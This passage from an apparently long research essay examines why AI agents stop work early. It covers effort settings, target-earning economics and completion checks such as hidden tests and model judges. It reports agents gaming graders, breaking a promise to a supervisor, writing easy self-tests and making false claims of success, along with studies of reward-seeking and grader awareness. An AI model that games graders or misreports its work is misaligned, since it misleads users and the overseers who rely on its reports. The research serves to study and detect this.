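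The best way to treat overlong answers may change during training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), leaving them out of training helped in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, when the limit was about 32,000, the model did better and wrote more concisely with a penalty for overlong answers. Kim and colleagues compromised by giving half the reward to runs that solved the task but hit a limit.

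Even the order in which runs finish can favour short ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a training system that starts updating the model on completed runs while others are still in progress. Short runs finish first, so they dominate the early batches. The system can discard some of the short runs to keep the model from learning to be too brief.

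### Effort settings

DeepSeek's report also explains how a single model can learn several stopping points. During training, the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the deduction per unit of reasoning depends on it:

k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ).

Here k₀ is the deduction at the lowest effort level used in training, b_min, and τ controls how quickly the deduction shrinks as effort rises. Training compares only attempts at the same effort level, so long high-effort answers aren't judged against short low-effort ones. DeepSeek's public "low", "high" and "max" settings correspond to effort levels of 50, 75 and 100.

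In the earlier example, each halving of the deduction added six or seven steps to the best length. Under the exponential formula, equal increases in effort divide the deduction by equal factors, so in that example they would add roughly equal numbers of steps.

The length penalty has to be strong enough for the model to learn to respond differently at each effort setting. In *e1* (2025), a model trained with a small penalty produced about the same number of tokens, with about the same accuracy, at every setting. The results were highly sensitive to the size of the penalty.

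In commercial models, higher effort can lengthen a run even when the extra work doesn't change the outcome. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting. As effort rose, the average run went from 14.7 model calls to 28.4, and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the added work in the study was checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest.

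Higher effort often raised the overall success rate. But when GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it newly solved five and failed eight it had solved before. The agent attempted each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that chance could explain such losses.

Less thinking doesn't always make a run shorter. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average of 21.5 calls to solve tasks that it solved in 5.4 calls at low effort. An agent that plans less within each call may need more calls to reach the same result.

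Some models hardly respond to the effort setting. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two reasoning models on puzzles and found that changing the setting had almost no effect on the length of their reasoning on arithmetic. The researchers think the setting mostly acts as an upper limit, while training determines how much reasoning each problem gets. The tests used single answers, so they are weaker evidence about long agent runs, where the setting can also change how much the agent checks its work.

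### Working for the grader

So far p(n) has been the real chance of passing. But if an agent works towards whatever it believes the grader checks, its stopping point depends on that belief. An agent that expects an easy check will decide sooner that it has done enough to pass. Fu proposes that this is why agents write easy tests for themselves and stop when those pass.

Reward-seeking is the tendency to act on beliefs about the grader. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model whose goal is to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs.

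Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described what AI models do, so the copies had no examples of model behavior to imitate. If both copies' code followed the grader's supposed preference, that version was reward-seeking.

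Later versions followed the grader more. The trend appeared when the researchers averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, whether the grader conflicted with the leadership, users or EU law. Behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

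| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers examined several other possible explanations, including better memory for the documents, and found none adequate. They also compared models before and after training that taught them to cheat on tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

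These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it predicts the grader will reward. But none of them measured when an agent ended its run, so Fu's claim that reward-seeking leads to early stopping is still an inference.

The social media post described earlier was one of several cases in which an early training version of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about a grader that nobody had mentioned. In another case in the system card, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking what the user meant, the model considered whether "the grader's environment" had a clock set to an earlier date. Anthropic found that such reasoning usually came up in tasks with small signs of artificiality, such as a bare computer with one usable application. The company interpreted the reasoning as a sign that the model,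 at that stage, put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding, but the finished model made fewer misleading claims of success than its predecessors.

Much of a model's awareness of grading may not appear in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The experiment did not address stopping.

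Fu cites an OpenAI training run without safety training, in which the share of alignment tests where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. This supports Fu's explanation less than it seems to, because the share stayed at zero on capability tests, which ordinary coding jobs resemble more closely. For the explanation to apply to coding jobs, models would have to guess about graders without mentioning it.

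### Copying where others stop

Agents might also stop early because they imitate their training data. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict human text, which is full of unfinished work, such as code samples that leave the rest to the reader. Developers then often fine-tune the model on example runs, and it may learn to stop where those runs stop.

This explanation became popular in late 2023, when users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave them outlines of code instead of complete programs. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling GPT-4 Turbo that it was either May or December, and got answers about 5% shorter for December. The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated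 the test and found no significant difference. Even a reliable difference would only have shown that the date in the prompt affected the length of single answers, not that the model had learned the habit from human writing.

There is better evidence that models learn how to end a run from the formats they have seen. Before Kim and colleagues trained their agent, they tested its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a harness that required a special "finish" action. About 96% of its runs reached the turn limit, and it solved 8.3% of tasks. In a simpler harness, where a plain reply ended the run, it solved 37.2%. A larger model solved 66.5% in both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the small model may have seen similar interactions in its earlier training, but its developer's public documentation doesn't confirm this. The two harnesses also differed in other ways, including their tools.

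*JET* (2026) uses imitation to move the stopping point earlier in agents that answer questions about code and tend to search for too long. After each step of an example run, the researchers make the agent answer several times, and another model scores the answers. They cut the run at the earliest step with the best average score, then add a written reason for stopping, followed by the answer. The agent then learns to imitate the shortened run.

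Examples that end too soon could presumably teach an agent to quit early by imitation. Training can also change run length without imitation. The reward experiments in *One Policy Is Enough* skipped the usual warm-up on example runs, and the number of tool calls still depended heavily on the reward. To compare the effects of examples and rewards directly, researchers could train copies of one model on examples that differ only in where they end, give each copy the same range of rewards, and measure how much work the copies leave undone on new tasks.

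## Whether agents behave like target earners

Training can make an agent work longer or quit sooner, but the length of a run doesn't show whether the agent stopped because it reached a level it treats as enough. A cab driver with a $160 target and one who gets tired may go home at the same hour. With both drivers and agents, researchers can distinguish these causes by changing another factor, such as pay or early luck, and observing how the stopping point changes.

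### Four signs of a target

An agent working towards a target score should leave four signs:

- Its stopping probability, the chance that it stops at a given moment if it is still working, jumps when its score reaches the target.
- The final scores of its runs bunch at that level.
- It works for less time when progress is easier.
- A head start makes it stop sooner.

None of these is conclusive, because an agent that weighs the gains from more work against the time and effort it takes can produce all four. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and each hour of work closes 20% of the gap between the current score and 100. A strict target earner stops at 70. An optimiser that values an hour at 5 points stops once another hour would add no more than that, which happens at 75. A third agent stops when it delivers its first complete version, which always takes 3 hours. The table shows how long each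 agent works and its final score when the task changes.

| Change to the task | Strict target earner | Gain-against-cost optimiser | Agent that stops on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 hours, 70 points | 6.2 hours, 75 points | 3 hours, 49 points |
| Each hour closes 40% of the gap | 2.4 hours, 70 points | 4.1 hours, 88 points | 3 hours, 78 points |
| The program starts at 30 points | 3.8 hours, 70 points | 4.6 hours, 75 points | 3 hours, 64 points |
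| A bonus adds 10 points without changing the work | 4.1 hours, 70 points | 6.2 hours, 85 points | 3 hours, 59 points |

In the unchanged task, the optimiser's runs would all end at 75 and the target earner's at 70, so both sets would bunch. A better starting program shortens both agents' work by the same 1.6 hours. Easier progress also shortens both agents' work, but the target earner still finishes at 70 while the optimiser continues to 88. The bonus distinguishes them most clearly because it brings the target closer without changing the value of further work, like the $20 tip in the cab example.

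The third agent mostly stops when it delivers its work, whatever the score. Its hours are the same in every row, although in practice an easier task might let it deliver sooner.

### The recorded runs

In the AutoLab and FrontierSWE recordings, the current score did not predict stopping once Zheng and colleagues accounted for delivery. In AutoLab, where the estimate is fairly precise, a score 10 points higher changed the chance of stopping in the next 2.5% of the budget by between −0.16 and +0.17 percentage points. Agents stopped in roughly 2.6% of steps of that size, so 10 extra points would raise the chance to about 2.8% at most.

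This is strong evidence that a score target doesn't dominate the decision to stop. It can't rule out an effect as small as the one among New York cab drivers, where Thakral and Tô found that 10% more income made a driver 3% more likely to stop. For an agent with 50 points, 10% more is 5 points, and the AutoLab range allows for 5 more points making the agent about 3% more likely to stop.

An average effect could also hide a jump at one level, because most of the runs compared would be on the same side of that level. Zheng and colleagues checked two levels on each benchmark and found one clear jump, at other models' median score on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, the estimate at the median was 2.3 percentage points (range −1.1 to 6.1), so a moderate jump is possible there too.

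The FrontierSWE result is the best sign of satisficing in these data, but it is weak. With four tests, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Agents also can't see how other models scored, so if the median matters to them, it is probably because it coincides with something they can observe, such as the first working version of a program. The analysis did not include a test of whether final scores bunch.

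One further result suggests that scores affect when agents stop. After a submission on AutoLab, the chance of stopping within one step was 1.3 percentage points higher for every 10 points on the agent's previous score. FrontierSWE showed no clear effect. The AutoLab figure need not conflict with the overall null result, since it covers only the moments after a submission. It fits an optimiser as well as it fits a target earner, because an agent with a high score has less to gain by continuing.

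A run that is ahead of a sibling run is closer to any target they share and has less room to improve, so both a target earner and a good optimiser should be more likely to stop. The agents barely reacted to being ahead, which counts against both descriptions.

Smaller agents also failed a more direct test of weighing gains against penalties. In the experiment with broken search tools, Zhang and colleagues told some agents that a correct answer was worth 1 point and each tool call took off 0.05. Another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points, and searching a permanently broken source couldn't do that. The three smaller models still waited for the deadline and did no better than when they knew only the budget. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question under the same scoring, but without regard to the evidence it had found.

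### A target of something handed in

The score results don't rule out a different target. An agent might work until it has something to hand in, with the quality of that work mattering much less. This would explain why agents stop after submitting, even when the submission doesn't improve the score.

The target can't be just any submission, though, because agents made about nine submissions per AutoLab run and kept working after most of them. Making more submissions raised the chance of stopping on AutoLab but had no detectable effect on FrontierSWE. The target also can't be whichever version the agent considers final, because it has to be defined independently of when work ended, as it does for cab drivers.

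One definition of "enough" is the first version that passes the tests the agent runs. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined about 6,000 runs of eight open models on real software bugs. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. This later work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In 80% to 87% of these runs in the first harness, the agent then submitted the patch it already had at the first passing test.

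So this agent did not stop at a first pass, even though its patch was usually ready. Fu, by contrast, describes agents that declare a task done after passing a couple of easy tests. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because in the first harness it includes an instruction to test edge cases before finishing. The tests also differed. Fu's agents wrote their own easy tests, while Yang and colleagues counted runs of the repository's tests.

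Training can create a threshold of this kind. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on its own runs, cut at the point where the same patch had passed twice in a row. When they showed the trained agent passing tests from the original agent's runs, its decisions differed from that rule in at most 2.2% of cases. A language model can therefore learn to stop at a fixed milestone, so failing to find one in an ordinary agent is evidence about its training rather than about what models can do.

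An agent may also miss a target that the user has stated, whereas a reliable target earner would continue until it reached the target. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect 10, 25, 50 or 100 items from software repositories. Each item was fairly easy to find. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

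Some of these failures happened because agents lost track of what they had already submitted, not because they decided to stop. In the controlled runs, larger targets also left less room for error, because agents were allowed 3 steps per item when the target was 10 items but only 1.8 when it was 100. The tasks gave no credit for extra items, so an agent that stopped at exactly 50 might have been behaving like a target earner or just following its instructions.

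### Why the fastest models stopped first

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 made the most progress per hour of work on AutoLab and were the first to stop. If we treat progress per hour as a wage, they seem to behave like cab drivers who go home early on good days.

In the figures from Zheng and colleagues, the model that gained points faster worked less, as a target earner would, but the two models don't fit a single shared target. After the first 5% of the budget, Gemini gained points at 1.9 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate per unit of working time. Gemini worked for about 34% of the remaining time and DeepSeek for about 80%. In the terms economists use for drivers, that is an elasticity of about −1.3, compared with −1 for a strict target earner. Two agents with the same target should gain the same amount, but Gemini stopped with a smaller gain than DeepSeek. Each model could have its own target, but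 then the comparison is a very weak test of target earning.

Dividing by hours worked can make agents that stop early look faster, even if no agent has a target. Suppose two equally fast agents each gain 30 points in the first hour, 15 in the second, 7.5 in the third and 3.75 in the fourth. If one stops after an hour and the other works all four, the first averages 30 points an hour and the second about 14. The early stopper looks twice as fast only because its average leaves out the slow hours, much as a cab driver's breaks pull down the average wage on long shifts.

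The division isn't the whole explanation, because both models were also fast when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven over the same early stretch of the budget. But that comparison doesn't establish why they stopped. A fast agent uses up the easy improvements sooner, so an optimiser might stop early too. The seven models also differ in training and much else, so a model's speed and its early stopping could have separate causes.

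The theory of target earning is about one worker facing different rates of pay, so the better comparison is between runs by one model on one task. In those runs, agents show no clear tendency to stop sooner when progress has gone well.

### How models choose between gains and losses

Researchers have tested language models for loss aversion more directly, mostly by offering them imaginary money. These tests can show whether a model responds differently to falling short than to going over, but they don't measure how long an agent works.

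In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to choose between sure amounts and gambles. From these choices they estimated each model's loss-aversion parameter, which is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. If value were proportional to money, a person with a parameter of 2 would risk losing £10 on a coin toss only if they could win more than £20. For the models, that threshold would range from £8.80 to £15.90.

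The same models also rated how good or bad each outcome would feel. When they rated outcomes one at a time, eight of the nine generally gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, this difference disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices, so asking an agent how it would feel to miss a target is a poor way to find out whether it has one.

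Other studies also find that models' attitudes to loss and risk vary. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice to several models. The theory described the larger models better, but some were more sensitive to losses and others to gains. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models and linked their attitude to risk to the wording of the scenario. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), the loss aversion in ChatGPT's and Qwen's choices changed depending on which human study the researchers had shown them, which looks more like imitation than a settled preference.

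Trading experiments provide better evidence of a reference point. Investors are often quicker to sell shares that have risen since purchase than shares that have fallen, although the purchase price doesn't help predict future returns. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found the same tendency in AI traders, even after accounting for each agent's expectations. The agents appear to have used the purchase price as a reference point. They could have learned this from human writing about investing, so the tendency may not extend to how a coding agent treats its score.

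*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether money already spent makes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B more likely to continue a project with poor prospects. Mentioning an earlier investment had no effect on the model, though in people it raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. The two results need not conflict, because the scenario stated outright that abandoning the project was the better choice.

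A model can also set itself a money target when the prompt encourages it to. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, a 2025 study, gave some models a prompt about goals in gambling tasks. With a balance of $200, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would aim for at least $500. In some cases, the model kept betting because it had not reached a goal of this kind. This fits target earning, but a target earner would also stop at $500, which a model that keeps raising its goal would never do.

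### Whether promised rewards change effort

A model might choose the larger of two rewards and still work no harder to get it. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewards affect performance by giving 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. However, the models had little room to try harder, because the researchers capped their output at 2,048 tokens and the models already did almost perfectly on some tasks.

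Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used longer writing tasks that left more room for effort. They inferred which outcomes each of seven models preferred from its choices between pairs. Then they told the model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the outcome the model preferred 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

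The models could do better work when the researchers directly asked them to perform well. Output produced with this appeal was preferred 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models' preferences were consistent enough to predict their choices, but didn't motivate them to work.

An incentive may have more effect if it is part of a task's payoffs. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how strongly models' behaviour responded to incentives in six tasks. In the two tasks where the incentive was part of the payoffs, the average response was 0.25 and 0.18 on the study's scale. In the other four, where the prompt only restated an aim the model already had, it was between 0.01 and 0.08.

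*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for loss aversion in effort. The researchers put short messages about money before a wide range of tasks. Threatening a loss raised effort and performance more than promising a reward in four of the five models tested, with Llama 3.1 as the exception. Another language model judged the effort, and the threat also made the answers longer.

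This resembles the behavior of a worker who tries harder to avoid a shortfall than to earn a surplus. But the study used old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each task required only a single response. A threat may also make a request sound more important, which could lengthen the answer even if the model had no reference point. The study did not measure whether effort dropped once a model had secured the money, as target earning predicts.

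### A reference point without wages

An agent lacks several things that the theory about cab drivers relies on. It earns no wage during a run and may not see its score. Rewards change its behaviour in training, before the run begins. It doesn't get tired as a driver does, although its context window may fill up. The user bears the cost of another hour, so the agent can't feel when the extra work stops being worthwhile.

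An agent also has no next working day, so it can't make the driver's mistake of judging each day separately. It can't save effort for its next task unless someone gives it a budget shared across tasks, though stopping early on an easy task may still waste an opportunity for the user.

However, a reference point needs none of these things. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the examples of an animal that needs enough food to survive the night and a person looking for an apartment. It also studies a simple learning program that compares results with a fixed satisfaction level. An action's value is the share of past trials in which the program took that action, multiplied by how far the action's results are above or below the level.

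Suppose the program has taken action A in 80% of trials and B in 20%. If A's results average 0.1 above the level and B's average 0.3 above it, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The program stays with A, although B's results are better on average. If both average 0.1 below the level, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.02, so the program switches to B. Its behaviour changes at the level even though it earns no wage, doesn't tire and has no dislike of losses. If the level is too high to reach, the program never settles on an action.

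This makes it possible for an AI agent to have a target, but doesn't make it likely. It also separates satisficing from target earning. A satisficer needs only a level at which it stops looking, while a target earner in the economic theory also works harder below that level than it otherwise would, because it counts falling short as a loss.

Researchers also can't assume that an agent would set its own target as a person would. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models and 175 people chose which of six potions to learn to make. People gradually explored and learned to make potions, and they differed widely in how they did it. Most of the models either kept using one solution that worked or performed surprisingly badly. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds, so it doesn't show when a model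 would choose to stop, though repeating a recipe that worked might look like being content with "enough".

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether an agent works toward a target by giving copies of it the same open-ended job, such as making a program faster, and varying three things independently. Each halving of the running time would earn either 10 or 20 points, so points would be easier to earn for some copies, though the work would be the same. Half the copies would start with a 20-point bonus, for instance for documentation already in the folder. Half would be told that earlier runs typically reached 60 points, and the rest that they reached 80.

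The score would have no upper limit, so the bonus wouldn't reduce how much an agent could still gain. The researchers would give every agent the same best-known running time so that agents wouldn't infer what is possible from the typical score. They could keep both figures truthful by taking them from different sets of real runs. The harness would also deduct 0.3 points per minute, so an optimiser would have a definite penalty to weigh.

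One precedent is *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), an experiment in which people chose when to stop a task that paid randomly varied amounts. Each item took longer than the one before, so earnings per minute fell as people worked. Each person did this three times, and the researchers could see how their stopping point changed with the pay.

Suppose the first halving takes the agent 10 minutes, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. Suppose also that a target earner adopts the typical score as its target and counts points before deductions, while an agent that stops on delivery hands in its work after two halvings. They would work for these times:

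| Condition | Target earner | Optimiser | Agent that stops on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per halving, no bonus, typical score of 60 | 210 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The same, but 20 points per halving | 60 minutes | 210 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The same as the first, but with a 20-point bonus | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The same as the first, but with a typical score of 80 | 360 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

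Doubling the points per halving makes the target earner stop earlier and the optimiser stop later. At 10 points per halving, the optimiser stops after the third halving, which takes off 9 points, because the fourth would take off 12. At 20 points, it stops after the sixth. The bonus and the typical score affect only the target earner.

Combining the three changes gives eight versions of the task. With 40 runs of each version, the researchers could test each change by comparing the 160 runs that have it with the 160 that don't. The time limit should be long enough, perhaps 12 hours, that few runs reach it. Comparing agents at the same minute, as in the time-matched contrast, would keep the researchers from mistaking a longer run for a response to the score.

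A separate test could check whether agents stop because they have handed something in. The harness would automatically grade the program every ten minutes and show agents their score without requiring a submission, but they could still submit work whenever they liked. If they tended to stop after submitting, regardless of the score, the bonus or the points per halving, the better explanation would be that their target is to hand something in.

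An agent might also ignore the numbers, as the studies of promised rewards suggest, so the harness should apply the points and deductions in the actual grading rather than only mention them in the prompt. Researchers could use a copy of the conversation to ask the agent what its current score is and how many points it would lose by working another minute, as Zhang and colleagues did with judgments of search results. They should also tell one extra group to stop at exactly 60 points. If those agents stopped there and the others didn't respond to the bonus or the typical score, an inability to follow a target would not explain the lack of response.

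The timing of the bonus could reveal a target that adjusts. If agents stopped sooner after receiving 20 unexpected points late in the run, but not after receiving them at the start, the pattern would match the one Thakral and Tô found in cab drivers. It would be easier to interpret than the cab data, because a fare can also take a driver to a part of town with fewer passengers, and the bonus would have no such side effect.

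## Checking completion and keeping agents at work

A developer can have the harness check an agent's work before letting it stop. The harness can run tests that the agent can't see, use a second model to judge the agent's claim that it has finished, or compare the run's score with the scores of other runs. If the check fails, the harness can send the agent back to work or start a fresh run. Both use more time and computation, and an agent that has to continue may do things the user didn't want.

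### Tests the agent can't see

Agents often check their work before they finish, but they often miss the problem. In *DeployBench*, where agents install research software, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose to stop in 32 failed runs. In all 32, the agent had first run a meaningful check, such as launching the installed program, but had tested the wrong target, used a weaker test than the benchmark's, or overlooked a requirement.

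Admissions of unfinished work were much more reliable. Of the 33 runs that agents ended by reporting partial success, only one passed. A harness could therefore keep an agent working whenever its report lists remaining work, without further testing.

For the other cases, somebody else can write tests and hide them from the agent. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 tasks in which agents improve the software used to train and run AI models. In one task, the agent could try its program on 63 texts, while the hidden tests used 1,812 others and covered three additional kinds of task. A program tuned to the 63 texts would probably do worse on the hidden tests.

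Hidden tests measure results, so they can miss an agent's failure to follow an instruction. In another Infrathon task, DeepSeek and Claude passed the visible tests with errors less than 40% of the allowed limit. But both had rounded some numbers after adding them, although the instructions required rounding first. A language model that reviewed submissions before the hidden tests detected the changed order and rejected both submissions.

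Most users also have no hidden tests for their tasks. Liu proposes a check that needs only the record of the run. The agent may declare completion only if it links every claim in its answer to a tool result in that record from which a program can recompute the claimed value. In the customer-service case, the agent measured an internet speed of 27.5 megabits per second and stopped anyway. It could not have linked a claim of 200 megabits per second to any measurement.

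Liu tested this on 48 synthetic tasks with planted faults. The rule allowed no unsafe completions in 288 cases, while the core of an existing completion checker allowed 252. But blocking a false claim doesn't finish the work. In a follow-up, agents recovered in only 18 of 66 runs, and 17 of those 18 then finished with supported claims. The rule also can't detect when a tool has returned wrong information.

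### A second model as judge

When work has no tests, a language model can read the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Its most serious error is accepting a failed run, because the harness then ends the work and reports it to the user as done.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured this error for agents that operate phones. The table shows how often two judges accepted failed runs, both across six judging methods and with a simple baseline.

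| Judge and method | Failed runs by agents from its own model family | Failed runs by other agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all six methods | 23.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, simple method | 37.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all six methods | 13.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, simple method | 11.9% | 26.7% |

GPT-5-mini seems to favour agents from its own family, though other judges also accepted those agents' failures unusually often. After allowing for this, its extra leniency was 11 percentage points with the simple method but only 2.1 points across all methods, which could be chance. Qwen judged its own family more strictly than other judges did. Using a judge from another company therefore isn't a dependable fix.

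Some of the accepted runs ended on a screen that looked like the right one. In others, the agent did only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest" or "nearest". Much the same mistakes lead agents to stop early, so a judge may miss the same problems the agent did.

Judges also seem to make more mistakes when evaluating better agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used patches from 35 coding agents for 250 software bugs, with test results showing which patches worked. On the same bugs, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Stronger agents' failures may look more like correct work, though the comparison can't establish the cause. The result suggests that developers should remeasure a judge's error rate whenever they change the agent.

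The agent's confidence can mislead a judge too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, agents wrote confidently whether or not their actions had worked, and judges took this confidence as evidence of success. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success among the types of agent that explicitly announce completion. These claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents explored little before declaring success.

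Asking an agent for a yes-or-no verdict on its own success helps a harness distinguish giving up from finishing. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that control robots end the run with the same command in both cases, but they must include this verdict. Astra wrongly reported success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Opus did so in 34.2% in one harness and 26.8% in another. Some failed attempts reached a limit before the agent gave a verdict, so these rates partly reflect how often each agent gave one.

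### Goal commands

Coding tools now offer completion checks as an ordinary feature. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command for Claude Code in which the user types a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. Each time Claude finishes a turn, a small, fast model receives the condition and the conversation so far. It returns one of three verdicts:

- If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the judge's reason as guidance.
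- If the condition is met, the goal ends.
- If the judge decides that the condition can never be met, the goal ends and the harness records a failure.

The judge can't run commands or open files. It has test results only if Claude has run the tests in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose a measurable end state and state how Claude should prove it. Users can also add a limit, such as stopping after 20 turns. If Claude answers several times in a row without using a tool, the harness returns control to the user.

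The harness delays the judge's verdict while background work is running. Once it has waited 30 minutes, it is due to send Claude a list of the running tasks and ask it to read their output and fix any that are stuck. This is a sensible safeguard against failures like the lapsed monitoring of pull requests described earlier.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command with the same name but leaves the decision to the agent. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal is both the first instruction and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is confident it has met the condition. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reports that the feature relies mainly on prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn, and that the loop also ends when the token budget runs out.

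In a May 2026 article in VentureBeat, Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr argued that Anthropic's separation of the agent from the judge is the better design because the model doing the work is the worst judge of whether it is finished. But the separation is only partial, since the agent still controls almost everything the judge sees. Neither company's guide says how often its command wrongly ends a goal.

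Checking after every turn also gives a judge many chances to accept unfinished work. Suppose it has a 20% chance of doing so at each check. If the errors were independent, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of making at least one in five turns. The true figure should be lower, because the judge rereads much of the same conversation each time and its errors are probably correlated. But its error rate on single verdicts will still understate how often it ends work on a long goal too soon.

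### Comparing a run with other runs

A judge can't determine whether an open-ended task, such as making a program faster, is complete. It is more useful to compare the agent's score with the scores other runs have reached. Zheng and colleagues use those scores to estimate how much improvement is still possible, then weigh the next step's expected gain against its cost, as in their stopping model.

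Suppose the next step has a 10% chance of improving the score, an improvement closes half the headroom on average, and taking the step carries a penalty of 0.5 points. For a run with 5 points of headroom, the expected gain is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25 points, which is less than the penalty, so the run should stop. For a run with 30 points of headroom, the expected gain is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points, so it should continue. The expected gain equals the penalty at 10 points of headroom.

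If the chance of improvement falls to 5% during a long dry spell, the break-even headroom rises to 20. A dry spell can therefore change the decision only for runs with between 10 and 20 points of headroom. The run with 30 points should still continue, because its expected gain of 0.75 exceeds the cost. A rule that ends every run after a long dry spell would stop it, and would lose even more by stopping a run with 60 points of headroom.

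Zheng and colleagues tested such rules by replaying recorded runs from AutoLab and FrontierSWE. When a rule ended a run, they ignored the rest of it, and when a rule called for a restart, they switched to another recorded run by the same model on the same task. They could score each rule exactly because both benchmarks had graded the work along the way.

The headroom rule checks a run after every 2.5% of the budget. It measures headroom against the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. It then looks up how much other models' runs typically gained over the next tenth of the budget from a similar headroom at a similar time, and ends the run if that gain is too small for the time it would take. At the setting that used half the budget on average, the rule required a gain of 15 points per full budget, or about 1.5 points over the next tenth. If the agent quits on its own,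 the harness starts a fresh run with the remaining time.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh run when the agent quits | A single run with the same declared budget | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a dry spell of 20% of the budget | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Replace a working run with a fresh one at 10% of the budget | Letting the run continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
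| Restart when the agent quits, but return the last attempt instead of the best | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |
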